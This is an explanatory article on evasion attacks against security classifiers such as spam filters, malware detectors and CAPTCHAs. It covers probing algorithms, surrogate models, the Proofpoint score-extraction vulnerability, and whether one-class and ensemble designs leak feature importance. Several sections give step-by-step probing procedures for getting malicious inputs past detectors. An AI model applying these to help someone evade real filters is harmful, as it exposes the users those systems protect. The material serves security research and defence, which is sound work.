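# How one-class and ensemble classifiers reveal feature importance to attackers, and how it can be hidden

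## Classifiers under attack and the claim that stronger designs reveal more

Many security systems rely on a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort inputs into classes. A spam filter, for example, sorts emails into those it delivers and those it blocks. Malware scanners, intrusion detectors and tests for automated accounts similarly classify files, network traffic and user behaviour. The classifier receives each input as a list of features, which are measured properties such as how often a word occurs or how fast a mouse moves. The most important features separate legitimate inputs from malicious ones well and strongly affect the decision, while others hardly matter. The classifier's accepted region is the set of all inputs it labels legitimate.

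Anyone who can use such a system can send it inputs, note which ones pass, work out which features matter, and then build malicious inputs to suit. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) argued that three popular ways of making classifiers harder to evade have a drawback their designers overlooked. These designs let a patient attacker learn so much about legitimate data that successful attacks are hard to tell from ordinary traffic. The researchers proposed keeping some informative features out of the deployed model.

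### What the attacker sees

*Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) illustrates the attacker's position with a CAPTCHA, a test that tells people from bots. Some CAPTCHAs record mouse movements instead of asking the user to decipher garbled text. In the example, the classifier uses two features, mouse speed and click time, and draws a straight line between people and bots. The attacker doesn't have the training data or know where the line is, but can easily guess that click time matters and find public charts of human reaction times. So the bot tries a series of click delays across the human range. Each attempt is a probe, an input sent to a deployed classifier to see whether it accepts or rejects it. The results show roughly where the line is, and the bot then clicks after a delay that passes.

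A spammer can probe a filter the same way, by sending two emails that differ only in the word "Sale". If the filter blocks only the email with the word, the word matters, and a lookalike spelling may get the message through. Encryption does little to prevent this because the probes use the same channel as everyone else's requests.

Sethi and Kantardzic assume that the attacker knows the number, type and range of the features, but not the kind of classifier, its parameters or its training data. Biggio and Roli point out in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field, that some knowledge of this sort is unavoidable. For example, adding code that never runs has no effect on a malware detector that watches programs as they run, so an attacker who does not know which kind of detector it is will learn nothing from such probes.

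An evasion attack makes a deployed classifier accept malicious inputs without changing its training data. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) call such attacks exploratory and distinguish them from causative attacks, which corrupt the training data.

### Targeted and indiscriminate attacks

Barreno and colleagues also sort attacks by how particular the attacker is. Their "shifty spammer" disguises spam to get it past a filter. The attack is targeted if the spammer has one chosen message to deliver and indiscriminate if any spam will do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes the indiscriminate attacker's goal as "any false negative", meaning any malicious input that the classifier accepts. The free-range attacker in *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues), who may alter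 the data at will, is an early version of the indiscriminate attacker.

In the research on evasion, a targeted attack usually means one that starts from a given malicious input and changes it as little as possible. (Some authors use "targeted" for an attack that aims at one particular wrong label, and Biggio and Roli warn against confusing the two. With only two classes there is just one wrong label, so that second sense has no work to do here.)

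What counts as a strong defence depends on whether the attacker is targeted or indiscriminate. Against a targeted attacker, a designer can measure strength by the number of features the attacker must alter, because each change takes the message further from the one the attacker wanted to send. A classifier that forces twenty changes is better than one that forces two. An indiscriminate attacker has no original message to stay close to, so strength depends on how much of the feature space the classifier accepts. A model that spreads its decision over many features may accept just as much of that space as a model that uses one. Sethi and colleagues criticise most earlier work for assuming that the attacker would give up once evasion took too much effort.

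It is unclear how many real attackers are this free. A bot can click at any speed, but modified malware still has to run. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) worked with a malware dataset, Bodmas, in which an attacker could modify only 17 of 2,381 features without breaking the file. Barreno and colleagues treat the range from targeted to indiscriminate attacks as a spectrum, which seems right because many attackers will be able to change some features but not others.

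### Preventing attacks and recovering from them

A defender can try to delay the first successful attack, or try to notice it quickly and repair the classifier. Sethi and colleagues call the first approach proactive security and the second reactive security. They measure the first by the time and effort an attacker needs to degrade the model, and the second by the time the defender needs to detect the damage and retrain. Biggio and Roli use the terms slightly differently. For them, a proactive designer simulates attacks before deployment and a reactive one waits for real attacks, so planning ahead for recovery would count as proactive.

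The history of spam shows why prevention seldom stops attackers for good. According to Biggio and Roli, spammers began hiding their text inside images in 2005. Defenders responded with signatures of known images and software that reads text in pictures. Spammers then covered the images with random noise, and defenders turned to classifiers that used visual features. Each time, defenders had to notice the new attack and find something that still separated it from legitimate mail.

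Such changes are studied in research on concept drift, where the distribution of data changes over time and a model trained on old examples slowly gets worse. Drift detectors ideally find the change without waiting for people to label new examples, since labelling is slow and expensive. Most detectors treat drift as unintentional. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) argues that drift caused by attackers is different, because only the malicious inputs change, and attackers change them in response to the deployed classifier in order to defeat it.

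Experiments by Yang and colleagues show that evading a classifier and escaping detection are separate problems. Their attacker knew a tenth of the training data, built substitute models from it, and looked for one modification that would disguise all malware. To succeed, a file had to pass the malware classifier and also stay out of the 500 most unusual samples, which a human analyst would inspect. Against the classifier alone, larger modifications worked better. On the Bodmas dataset, success rose from 77.7% to 100% as the permitted change grew from a quarter to three quarters of each feature's range. The defender then added CADE, a drift detector that measures how far a sample lies from the centre of each known class. With CADE in place, success could fall as the modifications grew, because extreme feature values were unlike anything in the training data.

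The result depends on the detector. Transcendent, which in these tests measured distance from a decision boundary, performed worse on some of the same large changes. Detectors can also miss some kinds of change. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (2024) gives the example of a statistical test that compares features one at a time, so it misses changes in how they vary together.

### Three designs meant to make evasion harder

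A one-class classifier learns from one class only, usually the legitimate one, and rejects whatever lies outside a boundary around it. An ordinary two-class classifier divides the whole feature space in two, and much of the legitimate side may contain no legitimate examples, which leaves room for an attacker's inputs. A tight one-class boundary excludes most of that empty space, so the classifier rarely accepts a random probe, and a malicious input has to resemble legitimate data on every feature at once. Researchers have proposed the design for detecting intrusions in industrial control systems, among other uses. One-class classifiers are known to generalise poorly, since they reject legitimate inputs that differ slightly from the training data, and for some data nobody can train an accurate one-class model.

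A feature-bagged ensemble is a group of models, each trained on a random subset of the features, that decide by vote. If a classifier relies on two or three telling features, an attacker can defeat it by faking those. Voting spreads the weight across the features, so the attacker must imitate a majority of them. According to Sethi and colleagues' survey of earlier work, Biggio, Fumera and Roli found in 2010 that random feature subsets help most when a very small number of features provide most of the discriminating power. When the weights are already even, training the models on random samples of the examples works better.

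A randomised ensemble keeps the group of models but answers each input with a randomly chosen member, or with a label drawn according to the members' votes. The decision boundary therefore shifts as an attacker tries to trace it. In 2012, Colbaugh and Glass proposed a version that splits the features into subsets, trains one classifier on each and picks among them for every input. Picking uniformly at random gave the best protection against an active adversary. Randomising lowers accuracy somewhat when nobody is attacking. Vorobeychik and Li showed in 2014 that uniform random choice is the best strategy against targeted attacks, but that the defender does best without randomisation against indiscriminate ones.

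### The claim and where it came from

According to Sethi and colleagues, all three designs are meant to put as much information from the training data as possible into the deployed model. They think this is a mistake in the long run, because an attacker with enough probes can learn whatever the model uses, and "a highly informative model will lead to a highly confident attack". "Leak" here means that the pattern of accepted and rejected probes reveals what legitimate data look like, not that the attacker steals the training data. If they are right, a classifier that is somewhat easier to evade can be the better choice, as long as the defender can still recognise the attacks that get through.

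The idea grew out of work on drift. Sethi and Kantardzic, at the University of Louisville, had developed a method that detects drift in unlabelled data by counting how many inputs fall where the classifier is unsure. The method was built for drift in general and assumed nothing about an adversary. An attacker who understood it could avoid the uncertain region. But if attacks depend on the deployed model, the defender can influence future attacks and can choose a model with later detection in mind. Sethi's 2017 doctoral dissertation at Louisville, with Kantardzic as committee chair, already proposed hiding features and obscuring their importance.

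Sethi and colleagues, including Lingyu Lyu and Jiashun Chen, turned this into a critique of the three designs in their 2018 paper in *WIREs Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery*. In *When Good Machine Learning Leads to Bad Security*, Kantardzic and Sethi (2018) argued more broadly that machine learning was not designed with security in mind and that its principles do not carry over to security unchanged. The claim thus has a short history, and its early statements come from one small group.

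### Data nullification

The argument is meant to avoid data nullification, a term Sethi and Kantardzic credit to *Approaches to adversarial drift* (Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues, 2013). In data nullification, attacks are so similar to legitimate data that no classifier using the same features can separate the two. Retraining is then useless, and the defender has to invent new features and collect new data. The defender may not notice the problem for some time, because the attacks fall in the same region of the feature space as legitimate inputs.

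Sethi and colleagues explain it with two binary features, X1 and X2. The only legitimate training sample is (1,1) and the only malicious one is (0,0). The defender deploys the rule "X1 or X2", which accepts any input with at least one 1. An attacker can therefore get in with (0,1), (1,0) or (1,1), and what the defender can do afterwards depends a good deal on which one the attacker uses.

| Input (X1, X2) | Answer under "X1 or X2" | New rule that blocks it and still accepts (1,1) |
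|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | Reject | None needed |
| (1,0) | Accept | Require X2 = 1 |
| (0,1) | Accept | Require X1 = 1 |
| (1,1) | Accept | None exists |

An attacker who picks at random among the three accepted inputs hits (1,1) one time in three. In the other two cases, the defender can recover by changing the rule. Sethi and colleagues use the term "adversarial uncertainty" for this doubt the attacker has about what the training data look like.

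Now suppose the defender deploys the stricter rule "X1 and X2". It accepts one input out of four instead of three, so a random probe succeeds less often. But the only accepted input is (1,1), so every successful attack is a case of data nullification. A single random probe finds (1,1) with probability 1/4 under either rule. The stricter rule removes the other accepted inputs, where an attacker might have stopped and left the defender able to recover. The argument therefore assumes an attacker who keeps probing until something works. If the attacker gives up early, the stricter rule prevents more attacks.

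The looser rule is also unsafe against a clever attacker. An attacker who notices that either X1 = 1 or X2 = 1 is enough for acceptance can set both, and so arrive at (1,1) without having seen the training data.

The example also assumes that an input can match legitimate data on every feature and still do harm. This is plausible for the CAPTCHA, since a bot that reproduced human mouse speeds and click times would still be a bot. It is much less plausible for the malware that Yang and colleagues studied, because an attacker who can change only 17 of the 2,381 features cannot copy the rest. Attackers can get around this by starting with a legitimate file. Sethi and Kantardzic describe attacks that hide malicious code inside a benign PDF, so that most of the features are legitimate from the start.

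### Kerckhoffs's principle

Any plan to hide feature importance from attackers conflicts with an old rule of security. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. By the same rule, a classifier's security should not depend on the attacker's ignorance of the system. Research on evasion mostly follows this rule. Barreno and colleagues prefer to overestimate what an attacker can do, and Biggio and Roli recommend measuring the worst case with tests in which the attacker knows everything, including the model's parameters.

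Sethi and colleagues deny that their proposal breaks the principle, because the attacker may know that both X1 and X2 exist and is misled only about whether X2 matters. This defence is weaker than it looks. When they introduce the principle, they say that one should always assume the adversary knows the system. When they defend their own design, they say it forbids only relying "solely" on missing information, which is a much easier standard to meet. An attacker who has read their paper knows that the defender may be holding features back, and so has reason to imitate legitimate values on every feature within reach, even those that probing suggests don't matter. The attacker would still have to find out the legitimate values of X2, which a model that ignores X2 cannot reveal through its accept and reject answers. Public data or the attacker's own record of legitimate behaviour might reveal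 them.

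## How an attacker learns a classifier from accept and reject answers

An attacker learns very little from one accept or reject answer, but can learn a great deal by choosing each probe based on earlier answers. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many probes a spammer needs to get a particular message past a filter with as few changes as possible. Their attacker can send any input to the classifier and see the answer, but doesn't know how the classifier weights the features.

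### Changing one feature at a time

The attacker starts with one email that the filter blocks and one that it delivers, and changes the features of the blocked email one by one to match the other. The two emails end up identical, so the filter's answer must change at some step, and the feature changed at that step affects the decision. Lowd and Meek call the versions just before and after that step a "sign witness", because comparing them also shows whether raising the feature makes rejection more or less likely. With n features, the search takes at most n probes.

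If the classifier is linear and its features are continuous, the attacker can also measure how much each feature matters. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and rejects the input if the total exceeds a threshold. The attacker starts from the sign witness and closes in on the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval in which the answer flips. The attacker then steps back to a point where the total is one unit below the threshold, and moves each of the other features in turn until the answer flips again. A feature that must move a distance t to flip the answer has a weight of size 1/t. For example, a feature that must move 0.5 has four times the weight of one that must move 2.

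An attacker who knows the classifier's weights can work out which disguise harms the message least. Lowd and Meek measure the harm as a weighted sum of the changes, since some changes hurt the message more than others. For example, removing the product's name from a sales pitch would hurt it more than removing most other words. The attacker then does best to change only the feature with the highest ratio of classifier weight to harm.

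Yes-or-no features, such as whether a word appears, are harder because the attacker can't change them by small amounts. A feature with a small weight changes the answer only when the other features bring the total very close to the threshold. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether such a feature can ever change the answer is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. But the attacker doesn't need to know this to disguise the spam. The attacker starts from the delivered email and repeatedly undoes one of its differences from the spam, or replaces two differences with one, as long as the result still gets through. When no such change remains, the email differs from the original spam in at most twice as many features as the best possible disguise.

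Lowd and Meek tested this on two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients. The filters used almost 290,000 yes-or-no features, but the attacker could change only words from a fixed list, except when searching for a first sign witness. The table gives results from 1,000 runs for each combination of filter and list.

| Words the attacker could change | Filter | Median words changed | Median probes | Most probes |
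|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

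More than half of the disguises had an adversarial cost at most 17% above the minimum. The figures exclude runs in which the attacker never found a first sign witness, which were 16.3% of those against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy. Even the lowest median was 9,000 test emails to disguise one message, which would be hard to send unnoticed. But Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and they expected that an attacker who knew something about spam could succeed with far fewer.

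### Why convex regions help the attacker

In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) extended the theory from linear classifiers to every classifier whose accepted or rejected region is convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Both regions of a linear classifier are convex. The results also cover a one-class classifier that accepts whatever lies inside a sphere, since its accepted region is convex.

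When the rejected region is convex and the cost is again a weighted sum of changes, the attacker can find the lowest cost of a disguise by repeatedly narrowing a range. With D features, the inputs within a given cost form a diamond around the original malicious input, with 2D corners that each change a single feature up or down. The attacker probes these corners. If the classifier accepts one, the attacker has found a disguise. If it rejects them all, it must also reject everything between them because the rejected region is convex, so no disguise exists at that cost or below. Either result narrows the range that contains the lowest cost, and the attacker repeats the test with a cost from the middle of the new range.

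This takes few probes. The CAPTCHA data that Sethi and Kantardzic later used has 26 features, which gives 52 corners. An attacker who knows the lowest cost only to within a factor of 1,000 can get within 10% of it in seven rounds, or at most 364 probes. Nelson and colleagues also describe a faster version and prove that no method can guarantee success with fewer than D probes.

If the accepted region is the convex one, as with many one-class classifiers, the corner test fails because the diamond may touch the accepted region between its corners. The attacker instead starts from a known accepted input and takes a random walk inside the accepted region until the samples cover it evenly. The attacker then finds the centre of the samples, discards the part of the region on the other side of that centre from the malicious input, and repeats this in what remains. The number of probes grows roughly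 as the fifth power of D. For 26 features that is about 12 million, before constant and logarithmic factors. Few attackers could send that many probes, although computer scientists call the method efficient because the number grows polynomially.

The number of probes needed also depends on how the attacker measures distance. Nelson and colleagues prove that if the rejected region is convex and the attacker minimises ordinary straight-line distance instead of a weighted sum, the number of probes grows exponentially with the number of features in the worst case. For 26 features and the same 10% precision, their bound exceeds a billion.

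None of these attacks on convex regions maps the whole boundary. That would generally take exponentially many probes, but finding one disguise that changes the attack only slightly often doesn't. The theorems are therefore better evidence that probing defeats classifiers than that it exposes everything a classifier has learned. They also assume that the attacker can submit any combination of feature values. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker has to send real objects, such as emails, and may not know how to build one with the desired features. The answers may also be noisy, and the attacker may know only some of the features.

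### Seed, explore and exploit

Lowd and Meek studied targeted attackers, as did Nelson and colleagues. An indiscriminate attacker mainly needs many inputs that pass. Sethi and Kantardzic divide this kind of attack into three phases, Seed-Explore-Exploit. In the seed phase, the attacker obtains a first accepted input, for example by trying random values or taking an email from a personal inbox. In the explore phase, the attacker sends probes, up to a limit set by time, money and the risk of detection. In the exploit phase, the attacker uses the answers to generate the actual attack, which should contain many more inputs than the attacker sent as probes.

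The attack samples also need to differ from one another, because if an attacker kept sending the same accepted input, the defender would only have to blacklist it. Sethi and Kantardzic consider attackers who want to force the defender to retrain the classifier, so they measure an attack's variety as well as its success.

### The anchor points attack

The first of the two attacks suits an attacker who needs to act quickly. It needs only one accepted input to start. For each probe, the attacker picks a random input from those accepted so far, adds random noise to its features and submits the result. If the classifier accepts the result, the attacker adds it to the collection of "anchor points" from which later probes can start.

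The amount of noise depends on how the search is going. For probe number i, after a accepted probes, the search radius is

R = R_min + (R_max − R_min) × a/i.

In the experiments every feature ran from 0 to 1, R_min was 0.1 and R_max was 0.5. If half the probes have passed, the radius is 0.3. It grows when most probes pass, so that the attacker covers more ground, and shrinks after many rejections, so that the attacker stays near inputs that worked. (The radius is the standard deviation of the noise, so some probes land further away.)

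To exploit the anchor points, the attacker picks two at random, adds a little noise to each and chooses a random point on the line between them. Repeating this 2,000 times gives 2,000 different attack samples without another probe. Blending works best when the accepted region is convex, because the line between two accepted points then stays inside it. If the region has gaps, some blends will fall into them.

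### The reverse engineering attack

A more patient attacker can build a surrogate, a private copy of the classifier. Most random probes reveal little because they land far from the boundary, where the answer is easy to predict. The reverse engineering attack instead places its probes near the boundary, using a technique that other researchers developed for choosing which examples people should label.

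The attacker needs one accepted and one rejected seed. Each probe then takes four steps:

1. Pick an accepted input and a rejected input at random from those collected so far.
2. Find the midpoint between them. The boundary crosses the line between the two inputs, so the midpoint tends to lie near it.
3. Draw a random direction and remove the part that points along this line, which leaves a direction at right angles to it.
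4. Move from the midpoint in that direction by a random distance, up to 0.25 in the experiments, and submit the result.

The sideways step spreads the probes along the boundary. Each answer adds a probe to the accepted or the rejected collection, so the attacker has more pairs to choose from when computing later midpoints. When the budget runs out, the attacker trains a classifier on all the labelled probes. Sethi and Kantardzic used a linear support vector machine (SVM), which draws a flat boundary with as wide a margin between the classes as possible.

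The attacker can now run the anchor points search on the surrogate instead of the real classifier, which requires no probes and carries no risk of detection. The surrogate's weights also give the attacker an explicit estimate of how much each feature matters. *'Security Theater'* (Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu, 2018) argues that an attacker with even a rough linear copy can make up for a lower success rate by sending more attacks.

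### What a thousand probes achieved

Sethi and Kantardzic measured success by the effective attack rate (EAR), the share of attack samples that the deployed classifier accepts. They tested both attacks on ten datasets. Seven came from general machine learning research, on subjects such as credit and cancer, and three came from security: spam, network intrusions (KDD99) and the CAPTCHA data. The attacker had 1,000 probes and made 2,000 attack samples. The results are averages over 30 runs.

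Against a linear SVM, the anchor points attack had an average EAR of about 0.98, and the reverse engineering attack had about 0.91. Before the attacks, the classifiers' measured accuracy was 91% to 100% on the three security datasets. Finding the seeds took fewer than 50 random inputs on average for every dataset.

The researchers then tested four other kinds of classifier for the defender, while the attacker still trained a linear surrogate. They also attacked models on Google's Cloud Prediction API, a service that trained a classifier on a customer's data without disclosing the classifier's type. The table shows the EAR for the security datasets.

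| Defender's classifier | Spam: anchor points | Spam: reverse engineering | Intrusions: anchor points | Intrusions: reverse engineering | CAPTCHA: anchor points | CAPTCHA: reverse engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Three nearest neighbours | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| SVM with a curved boundary | 0.48 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
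| Decision tree | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Random forest (50 trees) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Google's service | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The main exception is the decision tree for spam, which blocked about nine in ten attacks. According to Sethi and Kantardzic, the tree relied on a few key features, while the attacker's noise changed all features alike and rarely gave those few the right values. This complicates their later argument that simple models are easier to evade, because a model with few important features can be hard to evade when the attacker doesn't yet know which ones they are.

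Against the linear SVM, the reverse engineering attack had done worst on the spam data and two of the general datasets. Increasing the probe budget raised its EAR on these datasets to about 0.85 at around 1,500 probes, after which the EAR levelled off.

Reverse engineering also produced more varied attacks, which matters once the defender responds. In one test, the defender blacklisted all 2,000 attack samples and blocked any new input close to one of them. The attacker, unaware of this, generated another 2,000 in the same way. The blacklist stopped 45% of the new anchor point attacks on average, but for eight of the ten datasets it stopped none of the reverse engineering attacks.

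High EARs do not prove that the attacker has learned which features matter. On the spam data, the surrogate of Google's model classified only 48.1% of the original examples correctly, no better than random guessing, yet Google's model accepted every attack sample. Much of the success may come from how readily these classifiers accept unfamiliar inputs. On the cancer data, the linear SVM accepted 99% of the anchor point probes. With so many acceptances, the search radius was almost 0.5, or half the range of every feature, so the classifier must have accepted nearly everything in a very wide area. Sethi and Kantardzic don't report the EAR of purely random inputs, which would have shown how much the probing added.

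Sethi and Kantardzic's 1,000 probes are hard to compare directly with the 9,000 or 261,000 in Lowd and Meek's spam experiment. Lowd and Meek's attacker had to preserve a particular message and searched through thousands of words, while Sethi and Kantardzic's could submit any values for 57 numerical features, whether or not a real email could have them.

### The high-confidence filter

In 2018, Sethi and colleagues added a filter to the anchor points attack to test whether attackers could do more than get their inputs accepted. The filter runs between the explore and exploit phases and requires no new probes. The attacker uses it to discard accepted inputs that probably imitate legitimate data on only some of the features.

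Suppose a defender accepts any input with X1 or X2 above 0.5, while the legitimate data have high values on both. The defender accepts three quarters of the square of possible inputs, but only one of those quarters contains legitimate data. An ordinary anchor points attacker collects samples from all three quarters. The more sophisticated attacker uses the answers to the probes to train one model on X1 alone and another on X2 alone. The defender accepts every probe with a high X1 but only some with a low X1, so the first model associates high values of X1 with acceptance. The second does the same for X2. The attacker keeps only the samples that both models label legitimate, and these lie in the quarter with the legitimate data.

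With more features, the attacker trains a feature-bagged ensemble on the probes. Sethi and colleagues used 50 linear SVMs, each trained on a random half of the features. The attacker keeps an anchor point only if the shares of members voting "legitimate" and "malicious" differ by at least 0.8, which means that at least 90% of the members (45 of 50) agree. The attacker then blends the remaining anchor points as before.

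A high threshold leaves fewer anchor points, but the resulting attacks look legitimate in many respects, so a defender's own ensemble is less likely to disagree about them and raise the alarm. However, the filter can only combine information that the answers contain, so it doesn't help with features that the deployed model ignores.

### The Proofpoint email filter

Some deployed systems have given outsiders much more than a yes or no. The spam filter from Proofpoint, an email security company, wrote numerical scores into message headers, the technical lines that accompany an email. Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, published code that used collections of scored emails to train a copy of the scoring model. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an attacker could use insights from such a copy to write malicious emails that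 receive favourable scores. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, also records that the researchers' emails got past the live system.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that if someone wrote to an address that didn't exist, the customer's mail server could return the message with the scoring header attached. Each returned message gave the attacker another labelled example. A score is also more useful than a verdict because, if two emails differ by one word, the difference between their scores shows how much that word counts, even when the filter delivers both. Lowd and Meek's attacker, who sees only verdicts, has to search for the boundary to learn the same thing.

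Proofpoint rated the severity low, at 3.7 out of 10. According to the company, the copied score was an intermediate value that the product did not use directly to block spam, and the filter's rules changed every five minutes. Most customers also ran a second engine that updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. Proofpoint had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but its points about other engines and frequent updates are relevant because the theory and experiments on probing assume a single, unchanging classifier. The company advised customers to reject mail for non-existent addresses before it reached their servers. They could also remove the scoring header, which Proofpoint said would not make the filter less effective.

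## How much an accepted probe tells the attacker

Sethi and colleagues extend their two-feature example to N yes-or-no features to compare the designs by counting. The training data contain one legitimate sample, with every feature equal to 1, and one malicious sample, with every feature equal to 0. Each feature alone separates the two classes perfectly, so the defender can use any number of features from 1 to N. The attacker sends random probes, with every combination of 0s and 1s equally likely.

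### Five rules for ten features

Ten features give 1,024 possible inputs. The defender could deploy any of these rules:

- **Single feature:** accept if one particular feature is 1. A decision tree would learn a rule like this, because once one feature has separated the classes the others add nothing.
- **One-class, legitimate:** accept only if all ten features are 1.
- **One-class, malicious:** accept unless all ten features are 0, much as a blacklist does.
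- **Majority vote:** accept if more than half the features are 1. This represents a feature-bagged ensemble.
- **Random five:** pick five features at random and accept if all five are 1. This represents a randomised ensemble.

For each rule, Sethi and colleagues calculate the chance that a random probe passes and the adversarial certainty, which is the chance that an accepted probe coincides with the legitimate training sample. If the attacker stops at the first accepted probe, the adversarial certainty is also the chance of data nullification.

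| Rule | Inputs accepted | Chance that a random probe passes | Adversarial certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single feature | 512 | 1/2 | 1/512 |
| One-class, legitimate | 1 | 1/1,024 | 1 |
| One-class, malicious | 1,023 | 1,023/1,024 | 1/1,023 |
| Majority vote | 386 | 386/1,024 | 1/386 |
| Random five | 32 | 1/32 | 1/32 |

The paper's formulas give 1/2 and 1/512 for the majority vote, the same as for the single feature, but they don't account for ties. With ten features, 252 inputs have exactly five 1s, and a rule that requires more than half to be 1s rejects them all, leaving 386 accepted inputs instead of 512. The formulas are right when N is odd, since ties are then impossible, and the error for even N shrinks as N grows. The error doesn't change the paper's point that random probes pass a vote about as easily as they pass a single-feature rule.

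Only one accepted input is the legitimate sample, so adversarial certainty is one divided by the number of accepted inputs. The chance that a random probe passes is the number of accepted inputs divided by 1,024, so the product of the two is 1/1,024 for every rule. A defender who halves the accepted region therefore halves the chance that a probe passes and doubles the certainty. Because both measures depend only on the size of the accepted region, the table can't show whether one design leaks more than another with a region of the same size. The majority vote and the single feature get nearly the same values, although the majority vote depends on ten features.

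The figures also depend on how strict each rule is. A one-class rule that allowed one wrong feature would accept 11 inputs, and the certainty would drop from 1 to 1/11. If the random-five rule required only three of its five features to be 1, it would accept half of all inputs and have the same certainty as the single feature.

### Rare answers and informative answers

Information theory offers a way to measure what each answer reveals. Clark, Hunt and Malacaria (2007), in *A static analysis for quantifying information flow in a simple imperative language*, used it to measure how much a program's output discloses about secret data. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, so a rare event carries more than a common one. If a classifier accepts a random probe with probability p, the average information in its answer is the entropy

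H = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)).

For the one-class rule around the legitimate sample, p is 1/1,024. An acceptance carries 10 bits, exactly enough to single out one input among 1,024. A rejection carries 0.0014 bits because it eliminates only one candidate. Since almost every answer is a rejection, the average answer carries about 0.011 bits.

| Rule | Bits from an acceptance | Bits from a rejection | Average bits per probe |
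|---|---|---|---|
| Single feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One-class, legitimate | 10 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |
| One-class, malicious | 0.0014 | 10 | 0.011 |
| Majority vote | 1.41 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Random five (same five kept) | 5 | 0.046 | 0.20 |

An attacker learns little from a tight one-class model's average answer but, as Sethi and colleagues point out, a lot once a probe is accepted. A password check works the same way. Clark and colleagues compare two programs that check an attacker's guess against a secret k-bit number. If the program reports only whether the two are equal, the attacker needs about 2^(k−1) runs on average. If it reports whether the secret is smaller, the attacker can halve the range each time and needs at most k runs. For a ten-bit secret, that is about 512 runs on average with the first program and at most 10 with the second.

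An attacker can learn the classifier's rule without learning much about legitimate data. Suppose the attacker initially considers all 1,024 inputs equally likely to be the legitimate sample. Under the single-feature rule, probing can reveal which feature counts and which value it needs, which identifies one of 20 possible rules and gives the attacker about 4.3 bits. But this discloses the legitimate value of only one feature, and no number of probes will reveal the other nine. The majority vote accepts every input that matches the legitimate sample on at least six features, so an attacker who maps the whole accepted region can work out all ten values. This difference supports Sethi and colleagues' argument better than adversarial certainty does, because adversarial certainty is almost the same for both rules.

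Real attackers seldom start out knowing nothing. In one of Clark and colleagues' examples, an attacker gets a single guess at a password. If the attacker knows that the password is one of eight equally likely words, they learn about 0.54 bits on average from the answer. If all 2⁵⁶ possible passwords are equally likely, they learn less than 10⁻¹⁵ bits. The CAPTCHA attacker who looks up human reaction times also narrows the search before sending any probe.

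An attacker's prior beliefs can also be wrong. In *Belief in Information Flow*, Clarkson, Myers and Schneider describe an attacker who is 98% sure that a password is A and gives B and C a 1% chance each. The password is C. The attacker tries A, fails, and now thinks B and C are equally likely. The attacker is less certain than before but closer to the truth, so a measure based only on uncertainty would wrongly show that nothing leaked. Clarkson and colleagues therefore measure the accuracy of the attacker's beliefs.

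The same distinction applies to adversarial certainty, which is the attacker's chance of being right about the training data, though Sethi and colleagues describe it as the attacker's confidence. An attacker who gets one probe past the one-class rule has found the legitimate sample, but won't know this without knowing how strict the rule is. An attacker who has fully probed the single-feature rule may wrongly feel sure that the other nine features are irrelevant.

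### Changing one feature of an accepted sample

An attacker who already has an accepted sample can do much better than probe at random. The attacker changes one feature at a time and checks whether the classifier still accepts the modified sample, as Lowd and Meek's spammer did.

Under the one-class rule around the legitimate sample, all ten single changes lead to rejection, so the attacker can learn from ten probes that every feature matters and that they already have the right values. Under the single-feature rule, only one of the ten changes leads to rejection. The attacker can find that feature faster by changing half the remaining candidates at a time, which takes at most four probes.

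Under the majority vote, the result depends on how many 1s the sample has. If it has seven or more, the classifier still accepts it after any single change, so all ten features seem irrelevant. If it has exactly six, the minimum for acceptance, changing any 1 leads to rejection, but changing any 0 does not.

This gives the defender little protection. Of the 386 inputs that the vote accepts, 210 have exactly six 1s, so an accepted sample found at random is at the threshold 54% of the time. An attacker whose sample isn't there can get there in a few probes:

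1. Change the features one after another, keeping each change, until the classifier rejects the result. Starting from ten 1s, this takes five probes and leaves five 1s and five 0s, one short of a majority.
2. From this rejected input, change each of the other nine features separately. If the classifier accepts the result, the new value is the legitimate one. If it still rejects, the old value was.

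The feature whose change caused the rejection must have had its legitimate value before. The attacker has now found all ten values in 14 probes. The procedure takes at most 19 probes from any other accepted sample.

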